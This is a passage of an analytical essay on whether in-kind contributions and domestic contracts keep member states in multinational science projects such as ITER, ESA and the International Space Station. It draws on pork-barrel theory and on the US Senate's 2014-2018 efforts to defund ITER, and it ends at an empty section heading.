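# Using in-kind contracts and industrial return to keep countries in multinational science projects

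## Why would contracts at home keep a country in a joint project?

Governments sometimes build a large scientific facility together because none of them wants to carry the whole cost. These projects run for decades, and a member's government will probably change several times before the facility opens, so the partners have to worry that one of them will stop paying halfway through. Treaties deal with this partly through rules on leaving. Contracts provide a less formal protection. A member can provide finished components, services or staff instead of paying its whole share in money, which is called an in-kind contribution. Or the project can promise work to each member's companies. The contracts they receive because their country takes part are called that country's industrial return.

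Both arrangements are meant to build political support for the project at home. If a country spends ten years making magnets for a reactor, the workers who make them and the legislator who represents their town have a stake in the project. So do researchers and regional governments that gain from it. Together they form a domestic constituency that may defend the project when someone at home proposes to stop paying for it.

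Three projects supply most of the evidence on whether this works.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are the European Union (through Euratom, its nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Crews had installed six of the nine modules of the reactor's core by July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Xinhua's *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026) gives the mid-2030s as the expected start of full scientific operation.

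The European Space Agency (ESA) develops satellites and rockets for its member states under the *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975). Every member pays towards a common science programme, but most larger ventures are optional, and each member chooses whether to join them and how much to contribute.

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states run the International Space Station, a laboratory in low Earth orbit, under a January 1998 agreement (text in the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1998). An annex lists the hardware each partner must supply, such as a robotic servicing system from Canada and a pressurised laboratory from Europe.

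A recent ITER delivery illustrates how in-kind contributions work. The reactor's vacuum vessel, the chamber that will house the fusion reactions, consists of nine sectors. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that Fusion for Energy finished the last European one in October 2026 with Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto. Fusion for Energy is Europe's Domestic Agency, the body through which a member delivers its contributions under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). European public money went to the manufacturers, and the project received a finished component. ESA members instead send the agency money, and the agency buys from their firms, aiming for a balance between what each country pays and what its industry gets back.

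### Leaving, defunding and paying less

A joint project can lose a member's support in several ways, and contracts may help prevent one but not another. A state can withdraw by formally leaving the agreement that governs the project. Its legislature can defund the project by refusing to pay while the state remains a legal member. The state can also reduce its contribution, continuing to pay but less than its partners had counted on. The three founding agreements treat these cases differently.

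| Project | When a member may withdraw | What it still owes | How it can pay less and stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Once the agreement has been in force for ten years; never, for the host (Euratom) | Its share of the construction cost, plus a share of decommissioning if it leaves during operation | Only if the Council, where all members sit, agrees unanimously to change the shares |
| ESA | Once the convention has been in force for six years; exit takes effect at the end of the next financial year | Its share of payments under contract authority already approved | By staying out of optional programmes, or leaving one whose cost has overrun by more than 20% |
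| Space Station | At any time, on one year's notice | Duties on liability and on protecting data; Canada must also leave its hardware usable by the United States | By failing to obtain the money at home, since obligations depend on appropriated funds |

A government that leaves ITER during construction still owes its construction share, so leaving saves it very little. A legislature that has lost patience with the project therefore has more reason to withhold money while remaining a member than to withdraw. Under the space station agreement, each partner promises only its "best efforts" to obtain funds, so a parliament can refuse them without putting its country in breach.

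A manufacturer with a half-finished order stands to lose a lot if the legislature cuts off the money, and can be expected to fight that. It has much less reason to care about its country's legal status in the project as long as the orders keep coming. Contracts may even hurt the central organisation when a country reduces its contribution. A government that needs savings will look for the part of its payment that supports nobody at home, which is usually the cash it sends to the central organisation. It can protect every domestic order and still leave that organisation short of money.

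The domestic constituency for the project also shrinks as contracts end, because a company no longer has a stake once it has delivered its last part, unless it wins maintenance work or a follow-on order.

A list of who has stayed in a project is weaker evidence than budgets of whether contracts keep countries in. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions. Russian suppliers may be part of the reason, but the ITER agreement also contains no article on expelling a member, and leaving would not have freed Russia from its construction share.

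### From a contract to a vote

The argument that domestic constituencies keep a country in a project depends on five steps. A contract creates local income, the firm and its workers notice where that income comes from, they lobby, a legislator responds, and that legislator is able to affect whether the country stays. People who make the argument tend to state the first and last steps and assume the other three.

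A contract at home may not even raise local incomes. The winning firm may pass most of the work to suppliers abroad. Or it may already have a full order book, so the new job displaces another and local people earn roughly what they would have earned anyway. ESA's founders anticipated the supplier problem. Under their convention, a firm's nationality depends on where it has its registered office, where it makes decisions and does research, and where the work will be done. It isn't obvious what a treaty could do about displacement.

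For contracts to help keep a country in a project, somebody also has to notice them. A company four steps down a supply chain may machine valves for a reactor without knowing that the reactor exists, and a large company may know but earn so little from the order that no manager thinks about it. The American B-2 bomber is the standard example of how well contracts can protect a project, and of the publicity this requires. In a passage that the blog post *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States* reproduces, *The Atlantic*'s James Fallows describes how a group in Congress tried to cut the plane's funding in the late 1980s. The attempt failed once it became clear that work was going on in 46 states and 383 of the 435 congressional districts. Spreading the work was not enough by itself, because the main contractor, Northrop, had to release previously classified data to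 make this clear.

Lobbying takes time and money, and every supplier would rather another did it. This is probably less of a problem where one prime contractor has most to lose and can organise the rest. A deeper difficulty is that firms want orders and don't much mind who places them. If a government offers its fusion companies a national reactor in place of the international one, they may be happy with that. Taking part in the international project can also make a national reactor more realistic. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general, told Xinhua that China had started from extremely small laboratories with very little know-how and had become one of the world leaders in fusion. Companies with that experience need a joint project less than they did when they joined.

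The fourth link depends on what a legislator gains by responding. Diana Evans (2011), in *Pork Barrel Politics*, a survey of research on the US Congress, takes the usual answer from the political scientist David Mayhew. Voters reward members of Congress for bringing contracts to their district, and members can claim credit for that believably, which they can't do for fixing the economy. The response will be weaker from a legislator in a safe seat, or from one whose party wants to cut the programme on principle. It probably also depends on how much the area needs the money. *The American Warfare State* notes that most quantitative studies find no systematic effect of defence money on members' support for military spending, but argues that the effect appears after accounting for how heavily a local economy relies on the industry.

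Finally, the legislator needs influence over the decision. A member of the committee that writes the science budget can save a programme, but most legislators do not sit on that committee. In some cases, a head of government can give notice of withdrawal for reasons of security or foreign policy without legislators' approval, and the suppliers' representatives can object only afterwards.

The argument that contracts at home keep a country in a joint project depends on five steps, and it could easily fail even if each step is fairly likely to hold. If each held four times out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. Those figures are invented, but they show why a reader could find a vivid example of every step and still doubt the conclusion.

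### Why legislators count a cost as a benefit

The theory behind this comes from the study of American public works. Evans defines pork barrel projects as divisible benefits that go to particular places and that the whole population funds through taxes. Recipients each gain enough to organise in support of a project, but taxpayers don't organise against it because each loses so little that few ever find out. A project can therefore survive even if it costs more than it is worth.

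Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981), in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, turned this into a model of a legislature. Brian Knight (2003), in *Parochial Interests and the Centralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, gives a simple version with a vote added. There are J districts with N residents each. Spending of g in a district gives each resident there a benefit h(g), which rises with g but by less and less. All districts share the total bill, G, equally, so each pays G/J. A legislator votes for the package if the district's benefit is at least as large as its share of the bill:

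N·h(g) ≥ G/J

A planner who cared about the whole country would raise spending in a district until the last dollar brought its residents exactly one dollar of benefit, or N·h′(g) = 1. Weingast and his co-authors assume a norm under which each legislator chooses the spending for one district and the others go along with it. With J districts, that legislator counts the district's whole benefit but only 1/J of the cost, and so raises spending until N·h′(g) = 1/J. With 435 districts, the last dollar need bring less than a quarter of a cent of benefit. Economists call the prediction that more districts should mean more waste the law of 1/n. *The Law of 1/n Revisited* (Crowley 2019) notes that the evidence for it is mixed.

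Knight wrote about roads, which stay in the district, but a vacuum vessel sector is shipped away after it is built. Most suppliers' home towns get no facility they can use from a joint science project, so h(g) in the ordinary sense is close to zero there. They get the spending instead, so another feature of the 1981 model matters more here than the law of 1/n. To an economist, the wages of the welders who build the sector are a cost, because the welders could have been making something else. In the model, as Evans explains, money spent on a project counts politically as a benefit to the district that receives it. Without that assumption, there isn't much of a theory of domestic constituencies for projects like ITER.

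### An example with 435 districts

Suppose a programme costs the United States $1 billion a year and each of the 435 House districts pays an equal share, about $2.3 million. The government spends $800 million of the total at home and $200 million abroad. This example counts each dollar of contracts as a dollar of gain, which overstates the gain, and leaves out the value of the science for now.

| Districts that share the contracts | Each of them receives | Each of them pays | Net result for each of them | Net result for every other district |
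|---|---|---|---|---|
| 435 | $1.84 million | $2.30 million | −$0.46 million | – |
| 348 | $2.30 million | $2.30 million | 0 | −$2.30 million |
| 220 | $3.64 million | $2.30 million | +$1.34 million | −$2.30 million |

Spreading the contracts evenly across all 435 districts leaves every district slightly worse off, while concentrating them in 220 leaves a bare majority clearly better off at the expense of the other 215. The country as a whole loses $200 million either way. Because only 80% of the money stays at home, no district comes out ahead if the work is spread evenly over more than 80% of the districts, or 348 (the middle row).

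A sponsor who only has to win one vote should therefore aim for something like the bottom row. *A Contribution to the Theory of Pork Barrel Spending* (Chari and Cole, 1995) builds its model on this point: a bill's proponent needs the votes of half the legislature and so considers the costs to only half of it.

Yet contractors spread their work across districts. In the passage that the blog post quotes, Fallows describes the defence trade's working rule that a $10 million contract in one district wins one representative, two $5 million contracts in two districts are twice as good, and three $3 million contracts are better still. On the arithmetic above, this rule eventually becomes self-defeating unless representatives and voters notice contracts more than taxes. In the example, if they count a dollar of tax as less than 80 cents of contracts, all 435 districts feel better off under even spreading.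 In general, the threshold equals the share of the money spent at home, so if a country spends half its contribution abroad, its taxpayers must count a dollar of tax as less than 50 cents of contracts to feel better off.

That assumption is plausible enough. A district's share of the bill, $2.3 million, comes to about three dollars per resident a year. Residents don't see that amount listed separately on their tax returns, but they can see a contract being celebrated at a ribbon-cutting.

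*A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (Weingast, 1979) gives another argument for spreading benefits widely. Bare majorities shift, so a legislator cannot be sure of belonging to the next one. If every district has a project worth more than it costs, funding all of them gives each legislator about twice the expected gain of funding only the majority's. This argument doesn't apply well to a single programme with a fixed budget. In the example, a legislator who doesn't know which 220 districts will win expects to lose $0.46 million under either plan, though spreading the money evenly removes the uncertainty.

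People may also value the project for itself. The loss under even spreading is about 60 cents per resident a year, so a mild national liking for fusion research or spaceflight would offset it without any help from contracts. But the sums are too small to move many ordinary voters. *The Impact of Federal Spending on House Election Outcomes* (Levitt and Snyder, 1995) estimates that an extra $100 per head of federal spending, excluding transfers, is worth as much as 2% of the vote to an incumbent. Even the favoured 220 districts receive less than $5 per head here, which in proportion is worth about 0.1% of the vote. If contracts protect a programme of this size, they probably do so through a few people who care intensely, such as plant managers and union officials, and hardly at all through the wider electorate.

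### Who else is watching

Xinyuan Dai applied this kind of reasoning about public works to treaties. International agreements usually lack an enforcer, so Dai (2005), in *Why Comply?*, looks for enforcers within each country. An agreement makes some citizens better off and others worse off, which gives them reasons to reward or punish their government for complying. In Dai's game-theoretic model, the government's decision depends on these groups' electoral leverage and how well informed they are. International institutions can therefore influence compliance through the information these groups have. Dai illustrates the argument with the European agreements on acid rain.

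In a joint facility, taxpayers have far more votes than contractors, but they rarely know what the government is paying or has promised. Suppliers have few votes but are well informed, since they hear within weeks if an order stops. A project that wants defenders could therefore provide information instead of spending more money, for example by telling every district which of its companies make parts. Northrop did roughly this with the B-2.

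Dai's theory fits these projects imperfectly because it concerns compliance, and a state that gives a year's notice and leaves the space station has complied fully with its agreement. The theory applies best to defunding and late payment at ITER, where the obligation to contribute is firm.

A more serious problem is that opponents can organise as well. The political scientist Stephen Chaudoin argued in a working paper, discussed on the blog Duck of Minerva (2013), that when an institution mobilises the people who gain from compliance, those who stand to lose have good reason to respond. Dai (2006) also models competing groups in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* and finds that democracy helps compliance only under some conditions.

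The people who lose from a science project may be easier to organise than the standard story about taxpayers suggests. Many governments set a fixed total for research, or for energy, and then divide it among programmes. Under such a ceiling, an extra $100 million for an international reactor comes from a neighbouring programme rather than from taxpayers in general. That programme has its own laboratories, suppliers and allies in the legislature, who know exactly what they are losing. The costs are then about as concentrated as the benefits, and contracts lose most of the political advantage they were supposed to give. Whether a country budgets this way seems to be one of the main factors in whether contracts at home will keep it in a project.

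### Districts and ministries

Most of the theory is about the US Congress, which it fits unusually well. Members win their seats in single districts and write the spending bills themselves every year, and party leaders have limited means of punishing someone who votes for a local plant. Evans cites research by Douglas Arnold, who argued that federal agencies distribute benefits strategically to build support in Congress, a strategy that tends to favour members of the committees that oversee them. In such a system, it is useful to know how many districts have a contract.

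Spreading contracts across many constituencies protects a project much less in a typical parliamentary system. Ministers draft the budget, and the governing parties' members vote for it more or less as a block. A backbencher with a supplier in her constituency can write to the minister, but she will seldom vote against her own government's budget over it. Access to the minister matters more. One large national firm that the economics ministry regards as strategic may do more for a project than forty small suppliers in forty constituencies, so the spread of contracts that protects a programme in Washington could be close to useless elsewhere. Individual legislators also take no part in ESA's decisions. Its convention gives each state one vote in a council of government delegates, which sometimes meets at ministerial level.

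Democracies also differ in how well they comply with world trade rules. Rickard (2010), in *Democratic differences*, attributes this to electoral competition, which takes different forms under different electoral systems. There is no strong reason to expect science contracts to be an exception.

Europe's part in ITER is more complicated because the money comes mostly from the EU budget, while suppliers such as Ansaldo Nucleare and Walter Tosto are Italian. The Italian government is their natural defender, but it has to persuade other governments that have their own suppliers or none.

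In China and Russia, the link between contracts and staying in the project doesn't run through competitive elections. One of ITER's largest assembly contracts belongs to a consortium in which China Nuclear Power Engineering is a major partner, Bécoulet told Xinhua. That company is part of a state-owned group. It may well argue for ITER inside the Chinese government, but outsiders would have trouble telling its influence apart from the government's own policy.

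## How does ITER turn members' contributions into work at home?

Under the ITER Agreement, Euratom, as host, pays five-elevenths (45.5%) of the cost of building the reactor, and France covers a fifth of Euratom's share. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay one-eleventh (9.1%) each. Once the reactor operates, Euratom will pay 34% of the costs, Japan and the United States 13% each, and the other four members 10% each.

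Members contribute much of their construction share as finished parts. ITER's *Plant Description Document* (2001) already based its cost estimates on members contributing mainly whole systems or components. Europe's first budget for its share, about €2.7 billion in 2008 values, set aside €1.7 billion for parts and €1 billion for cash, so 63% was in kind. The United States has kept more of its money at home. By the end of 2023 it had spent $2.9 billion on ITER in 2023 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), and had sent the project about €520 million in cash. Depending on exchange rates and inflation, the cash was between a fifth and a quarter of the total, close to the 20% in the example with 435 districts.

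### How a part earns credit

Two countries may make equally useful parts at very different prices, so the members needed a way to compare contributions that didn't depend on price. They agreed a value for each part in advance, in an ITER Unit of Account worth $1,000 at 1989 prices. A member earns credit for that value when it delivers the part, whatever its firms charged. If a magnet costs twice the estimate, the country making it pays the difference and earns no extra credit. Fusion for Energy also points out that contributions in kind don't depend on the value of each country's currency.

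The ITER Organization, the central body that runs the site, published these totals in its annual report for 2024:

| Member | Credit for parts by end of 2024 (thousand units) | Cash paid by end of 2024 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 657 | 2,361 |
| Japan | 358 | 441 |
| China | 190 | 505 |
| India | 185 | 496 |
| South Korea | 174 | 493 |
| Russia | 133 | 475 |
| United States | 110 | 581 |

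Japan and the United States owe the same share of construction, yet Japan has earned more than three times as much credit. Most of the difference probably reflects which parts were due first. Europe also pays Japan for some work.

The American figure is also low because it leaves out money spent on unfinished parts and on costs above the agreed values. Adjusted for US inflation, a unit is worth roughly $2,600 at 2024 prices, so the credit comes to less than $300 million. But by December 2023, US ITER, the American Domestic Agency, had awarded or committed more than $1.4 billion to companies, universities and national laboratories (US ITER, 2024). That total includes cost overruns, which are a loss to the treasury but still pay wages where the supplier is based.

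The ITER Organization and a Domestic Agency first sign a Procurement Arrangement, which assigns a part to that agency and sets the credit for it. The agency then invites bids, mostly from companies in its own territory, though it can buy elsewhere. *US Contributions to ITER* (Sauthoff, 2014) reports that American firms had won more than $55 million of orders from Europe by 2014. The winning company makes the part, the agency ships it to France, and the ITER Organization releases the credit once the agency has met the terms of the arrangement. For large packages, it releases the credit in stages, and by the end of 2024 the United States had received 65% of the credit for its largest magnet. If a legislature stops the money halfway, its country has an unfinished part, gets no credit for the remainder and is still bound by its obligation.

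### Why six members made the same cable

Eighteen large coils surround the reactor's vacuum vessel, and six of the seven members, all except India, made the superconducting cable for them. According to the ITER Organization's report, Japan did 25% of the work, South Korea 20.2%, Russia 19.3%, the United States 7.8% and China 7.5%, which leaves about a fifth for Europe. Members also divided the production of 24 gyrotrons, the tubes that heat the plasma with microwaves. Japan and Russia each make eight, and India makes two.

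One or two factories could presumably have made all the cable with somewhat less cost and delay. But a government that hopes to build its own fusion power stations wants its industry to know how to make the hard parts, and superconducting magnets are among the hardest. A member that supplied only pumps and steel frames would have contributed its one-eleventh share and learned little. In the agreement's preamble, as reproduced by the U.S. Department of Energy, members promise to share technological benefits equally. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress required in 2005 that the American share of high-technology components be at least proportionate to what the country paid.

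The other members' agencies describe their contracts in similar terms. In *Fusion Development in China*, a talk to an industry forum, Min Wang, deputy head of China's agency, described annual meetings at which the makers of magnet cable exchanged lessons (Wang, 2025). India's presentation at the same forum listed, component by component, the welding and precision engineering that Indian firms had learned. Some systems may also have been divided among members because a few systems account for much of the reactor's cost, which would make it hard to give six members equal shares otherwise.

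Splitting a system among several suppliers makes each one easier to replace. For example, South Korea built four of the nine vacuum vessel sectors, two of them under a direct contract with the ITER Organization. A company that is the only supplier of a component has a stronger argument when its government considers cutting the funding.

### One magnet from assignment to delivery

One such part is the central solenoid, a stack of six coils that stands in the hole of the doughnut-shaped reactor and drives an electric current through the plasma. It is 18 metres tall and weighs about 1,000 tonnes. ITER assigned the coils, their support structure and the assembly tools to the United States, and the superconducting cable inside the coils to Japan.

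According to the ITER Organization's *Important steps forward for the central solenoid*, US ITER, based at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, invited bids for the solenoid's coils in late 2010 and expected the first coil in 2016. In July 2011 UT-Battelle, which runs the laboratory, gave the work to General Atomics of San Diego under a subcontract funded by the Department of Energy (General Atomics, 2011). The order was for seven coils, including a spare.

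Before it could make the coils, General Atomics had to build a factory with eleven work stations in Poway, near San Diego. One machine unspooled and straightened the Japanese cable and wound it into a coil. A furnace seven metres high baked the coil, and another station wrapped each turn in fibreglass tape. Workers later filled the gaps with resin under vacuum and tested the coil at full current. Sauthoff (2015), in *Status of US ITER Contributions*, reported that only two stations were running in December 2014 and that the first production coil was still being wound a year later. In June 2023, Solomon (2023), a company vice president, told Congress in *Written Testimony of Wayne Solomon, PhD* that General Atomics had recently shipped the third coil. The sixth reached France in September 2025.

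Other companies made the frame that holds the coils together. Its more than 9,000 parts came from eight American suppliers in six states, according to the ITER Organization's *All elements of central solenoid structure now at ITER*. Petersen in Ogden, Utah, machined heavy steel blocks, and Superbolt in Carnegie, Pennsylvania, made bolts. Some of the early money went abroad, to a German company that forged the prototype of the 15-metre tie plates that clamp the stack, but Scot Forge in Illinois forged the first production piece.

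US ITER's *Central Solenoid* (2025) lists 14 contributors to the magnet in 11 states, including a university laboratory in Florida. Eleven states is a respectable spread for one component, but well short of the 46 that US ITER cites for its whole programme.

### Eight hundred companies in 46 states

US ITER's *Industry Impact* (2026), a fact sheet from February, lists more than 800 American companies in 46 states, the same number of states as for the B-2 bomber. US ITER routinely publishes its list. US ITER (2025) gives the towns, with 39 in California and one each in nine states, including Wyoming, Iowa and Hawaii. The list seems not to have been checked closely, since Kennesaw, a suburb of Atlanta, appears under Georgia, Kentucky and Pennsylvania.

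None of these documents shows how much money went to each state or town. The national totals also differ, with the September 2025 list giving more than $1.7 billion and US ITER's *Project Update* (2026) giving more than $1.5 billion. The available figures suggest that the money is much more concentrated than it appears on the map.

Over a third of this money has gone to the US government's own laboratories. US ITER told the Congressional Research Service that by December 2023 the laboratories had received more than $500 million and industry more than $900 million. Oak Ridge manages the programme, with partner laboratories in New Jersey and South Carolina.

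The 800 companies received $900 million over more than 15 years, an average of about $1.1 million each, but the money was not shared equally. Two orders for magnet wire in 2009, to companies in Connecticut and New Jersey, were worth $33.6 million together, according to *U.S. ITER awards contracts worth $33 million for materials for ITER's largest magnets* (2009). That equals the average receipts of about 30 suppliers. The typical company must have received far less than the average, and for many, ITER was probably one small order among hundreds.

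US ITER's selection of "key contracts and awards" has 33 entries in 18 states. If a representative needs a sizeable employer at home before making an effort for ITER, 18 is a better guide than 46. The larger number is also easy to reach, because a single purchase order adds a state. US ITER (2018) already claimed 44 states in a brochure.

### Europe's agency and India's

Fusion for Energy buys European parts without any rule that each country should get back what it pays, and contracts are spread unevenly as a result. CSIL's *Fusion for Energy Impact on Europe's Economy and Industrial Competitiveness (2018-2024)*, an assessment that the agency commissioned from the Milan research firm, finds that France received around 60% of contract payments. Much of that is because 53% of the contract money went into construction, and the site is in Provence. Spanish and Italian companies also did well.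 Most other countries received less than their share of European industry would suggest, and their governments have asked why.

The assessment also examines whether the contracts created work or only moved it, which the American figures don't show. CSIL used a model of the European economy to compare the €5.6 billion that Fusion for Energy spent in those seven years with three other ways governments could have used the money.

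| Alternative use of the money | Extra value added from spending it on fusion | Extra employment |
|---|---|---|
| Governments save it | €5.95 billion | 39,000 job-years |
| Governments cut taxes | €3.95 billion | 16,800 job-years |
| Governments fund a general investment programme | €0.37 billion | 5,500 job-years |

A job-year is one job for one year, so the top row amounts to about 5,600 jobs at any time across Europe and the bottom row to about 800. The top row is closer to what suppliers and unions see, since their jobs depend on the orders. A finance minister with other projects to fund should care more about the bottom row. The figures come from a model, and the small advantage in the bottom row could easily disappear under different assumptions.

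CSIL also surveyed suppliers, and 77% of those that replied reported better technical know-how, while nearly half reported higher turnover. A statistical analysis found that the contracts raised employment, but found no significant effect on turnover or assets within two years. More firms had added highly skilled posts (41%) than lower-skilled ones (9%). ITER seems to leave European companies with specialised teams that need further fusion work, which could tie them to fusion in general rather than to ITER.

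India and the United States each owe a one-eleventh share of ITER, but India bought its parts through 50 contracts and the United States through more than 1,000, according to the ITER Organization's report. The same report lists 800 contracts for Russia. China has signed over 93, with some 30 main suppliers according to Wang.

Larsen & Toubro dominates the Indian contribution. It built the cryostat, a steel chamber 30 metres wide that encloses the reactor, at its works in Gujarat. It also supplied some of the shielding inside the vacuum vessel and, with several other Indian firms, the cooling water system. Having so few suppliers may not matter much in a parliamentary system like India's, where access to ministers counts for more than the spread of contracts, though it would worry an American project office.

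### What remains when the orders end

US ITER sent the last pieces of the solenoid to France in spring 2026. The ITER Organization's *US ITER completes central solenoid procurement package* confirms that the United States will now receive credit for the whole magnet. The ITER Organization is stacking the coils itself, with technical support from Oak Ridge. The finished magnet will stand on its platform until all nine vacuum vessel sectors are in place, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *US ITER completes solenoid deliveries*.

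ITER plans its first plasma for 2034 and does not expect full operation until 2039, so the companies that made the magnet will have finished at least eight years before anyone switches it on. The deliveries also ended soon after the Trump administration proposed cutting ITER's budget, according to ENR's *ITER Magnet Milestone Tests Fusion's Construction Supply Chain*.

American industry still has ITER work to defend. The solenoid was only the third of 13 American systems to be completed, US ITER reports. According to the Congressional Research Service, cooling and vacuum equipment is due around 2029, a plant that processes the reactor's exhaust gases in 2030, and the last heating lines in 2033. US ITER expects to complete its hardware in December 2035. But different companies will do much of this work, and a bolt maker in Pennsylvania gains nothing from an order for fuel-processing equipment.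 The number of states on the map can therefore stay at 46 even if almost all the firms with current orders change.

General Atomics has more reasons than most suppliers to stay interested in ITER. According to Solomon, it is also developing microwave lines, measuring instruments and control software for the project. But it has 12,500 employees, makes drones, and works with private fusion companies. It also operates DIII-D, the largest magnetic fusion experiment in the United States, for the Department of Energy. ITER and DIII-D are funded from the same federal fusion budget, of which ITER received about 30% in 2024, so a cut to ITER could free money for DIII-D. The company's lobbyists would presumably prefer to have both funded, but if they had to choose after the magnet had shipped, they might not choose ITER.

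The smaller suppliers have new customers as well. Laban Coblentz, ITER's head of communication, estimates that the number of fusion companies worldwide has grown from perhaps five a decade ago to roughly 45 now, and says they buy from firms that learned the trade on ITER. Defence Industry Europe's *General Atomics completes world's largest superconducting magnet for international fusion project* mentions newer kinds of magnets and components outside fusion as possible uses for what the company learned. Through their ITER contracts, these firms have gained a way to manage without ITER, much as China did.

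Other members are further along with some components than with others. By the end of 2024, Japan had delivered all its large magnet coils but had earned no credit for several heating components. India had received about 94% of the credit for its cryostat and under 6% for its radio-frequency power sources. Russia had barely begun on its panels for the reactor's inner wall. Each of these members still has large orders to place or complete, so its government will have to answer to suppliers for some years.

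France's share of the work is the most secure, because assembly, maintenance and operation all happen there. Of the ITER Organization's 1,092 staff at the end of 2024, 64% came from Euratom countries and 41 were American. When operation begins, the United States' share of the cost will rise from 9% to 13%, but its factories will get few orders.

Among ITER's American supporters, the national laboratories will probably defend it the longest, because Oak Ridge has a programme to manage until the hardware is complete. After that, most of the benefit goes to physicists. The 2005 law requires that American researchers be able to run an equitable share of the experiments, which matters a great deal to them but employs very few people in Utah or Indiana.

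## Did ITER's contracts protect it when members' support failed?

The hardest test of ITER's contracts came in the US Senate. The United States had left the project in 1998, rejoined in 2003 and cut nearly all of its contribution for 2008, but it had few contracts to lose in those years. By 2014, General Atomics was equipping its magnet factory in California, and Oak Ridge was buying parts from companies across the country. The Senate's appropriations committee still tried to end the funding four years in a row.

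The House and Senate each draft a spending bill for the Department of Energy, then negotiate a final version. A subcommittee on energy and water writes each chamber's first draft, so its leaders have more say over ITER than almost anyone else in Congress. In the Senate, they were Lamar Alexander, a Republican from Tennessee, where the American contribution is managed, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat from California, where the largest contractor is based. If contracts create defenders, these two should have been ITER's strongest supporters in the Senate.

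### Four attempts to end the funding

In June 2014 their subcommittee approved a bill ordering the United States to withdraw from ITER (Kramer 2014, *Senate panel orders US withdrawal from ITER*). Alexander said that leaving would save taxpayers at least $3.9 billion and perhaps $6.5 billion, but those figures were estimates of the entire American share of construction, and the department had already spent $692 million of it. He also seems to have assumed that the United States could leave without paying the rest. The ITER agreement did not provide for leaving before 2017, and a Senate staff member acknowledged that an early exit would require negotiations with the other six members and might bring penalties.

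Feinstein had long complained about rising costs and poor management, with good reason. The department had put the American share at $1.1 billion in 2005, and by 2014 the estimate had grown by nearly $3 billion. An independent review in 2013 had found serious management problems in the central organisation. The same review alarmed the House committee, but it drew the opposite conclusion and offered $225 million, $75 million more than the administration had requested. It thought a smaller sum would delay construction by up to two years and raise costs further.

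The Senate bill left ITER $75 million to pay for contracts already signed with American industry. This was a cheap way to separate the suppliers from the project, because a company with a signed order would have finished the work and been paid. Only companies hoping for later orders would have lost anything. Existing contracts don't give a project much protection if legislators can buy them out for a small part of what they expect to save.

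In the following years the committee offered nothing at all.

| Budget year | Administration's request ($ million) | House committee | Senate committee | Final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 150 | 225 | 75, for signed contracts | 150 |
| 2016 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 115 |
| 2017 | 125 | 125 | 0 | 50 |
| 2018 | 63 | 63 | 0 | 122 |

*House and Senate Appropriations Disagree on ITER* (2016) reproduces both committees' reasoning for the 2017 budget. The senators wrote that ITER "continues to crowd out other Federal science investments", including domestic fusion research, supercomputing and materials science. The House committee still thought ITER could transform the understanding of fusion, but doubted it could be finished at a reasonable cost. *Senate Moving Fast on DOE Spending Bill that Defunds ITER* (Ambrose, 2016) quotes Alexander listing the cut as an example of eliminating wasteful spending.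 Feinstein called it a tough decision that the committee had to make to invest in American laboratories and universities.

ITER's wide spread of small contracts gave it no visible help when the full Senate committee voted on that bill. The committee approved it unanimously, although most of the senators probably had at least one ITER supplier in their states, since US ITER claimed suppliers in 44 states two years later. ITER's $125 million equaled only 0.4% of the $30.7 billion that the bill gave the department, and few senators would oppose a bill of that size over a supplier with a million-dollar order.

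Congress had meanwhile ordered the Energy Secretary, Ernest Moniz, to recommend by May 2016 whether the United States should stay in ITER. According to Ambrose, both chambers had indicated that a firm answer might change their positions, but Moniz did not give one. He advised staying through the 2018 budget year and then reassessing (Ambrose, 2017, *FY18 Appropriations Bills*). Moniz considered ITER the best candidate to demonstrate a sustained burning plasma, which produces most of its own heat. He also warned that paying for ITER without a larger budget would delay other facilities. Alexander cited this warning, and in 2017 the Senate committee again proposed no money for ITER.

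The House succeeded every year in keeping the United States in ITER, but Congress cut annual funding from about $200 million in 2014 to about $50 million in 2017. Three years earlier, the House had considered about $150 million too little.

### Oak Ridge had other uses for the money

In a statement that Ambrose quotes, Alexander said that instead of ITER he wanted an upgrade to an X-ray source at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, a new generation of supercomputers, and the Second Target Station, an extension of the neutron source at Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge also runs one of the department's main supercomputing centres. So when the Tennessee senator opposed ITER, he was asking for something that he thought would serve his state's laboratory better.

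The Senate's 2018 bill shows how well this could work out for Oak Ridge. It raised the supercomputing centre's funding by $40 million and provided $26 million to start a power upgrade at the neutron source. The $66 million total was slightly more than the $63 million the administration had requested for ITER. Oak Ridge would have passed most of the ITER money on to companies and laboratories elsewhere, while the computers and the neutron source would stay in Tennessee and employ people there for decades.

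Suppose that Oak Ridge keeps 30 cents of every ITER dollar and 80 cents of every dollar spent on a new facility of its own. These figures are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. Moving $100 million from ITER to the new facility would leave the laboratory $50 million better off. Even if it wasn't sure of getting the freed money, it would gain on average from the cut to ITER as long as its chance of getting the money was above about 38%. An ordinary member of Congress with a valve maker in the district can't count on getting the money, because it could go anywhere. The chairman of the subcommittee that divides the money can be fairly confident of where it will go. The legislators whose support a project most needs are therefore also the ones best able to move its money to something they prefer.

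The same Senate bill also funded rival projects in California, with $20 million to upgrade an X-ray source at Berkeley and $6 million for another at Stanford. It directed the department to give priority to DIII-D, the reactor General Atomics runs in California, so the company would have lost its ITER funding but kept the department's support for that reactor.

The Senate had argued in 2016 that ITER was crowding out fusion research at home. Its committee cast some doubt on that argument a year later, when it proposed to cut ITER and also reduce the fusion research budget by 30%, to $232 million. The committee gave computing and materials science priority over fusion of any kind.

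### What kept the money coming

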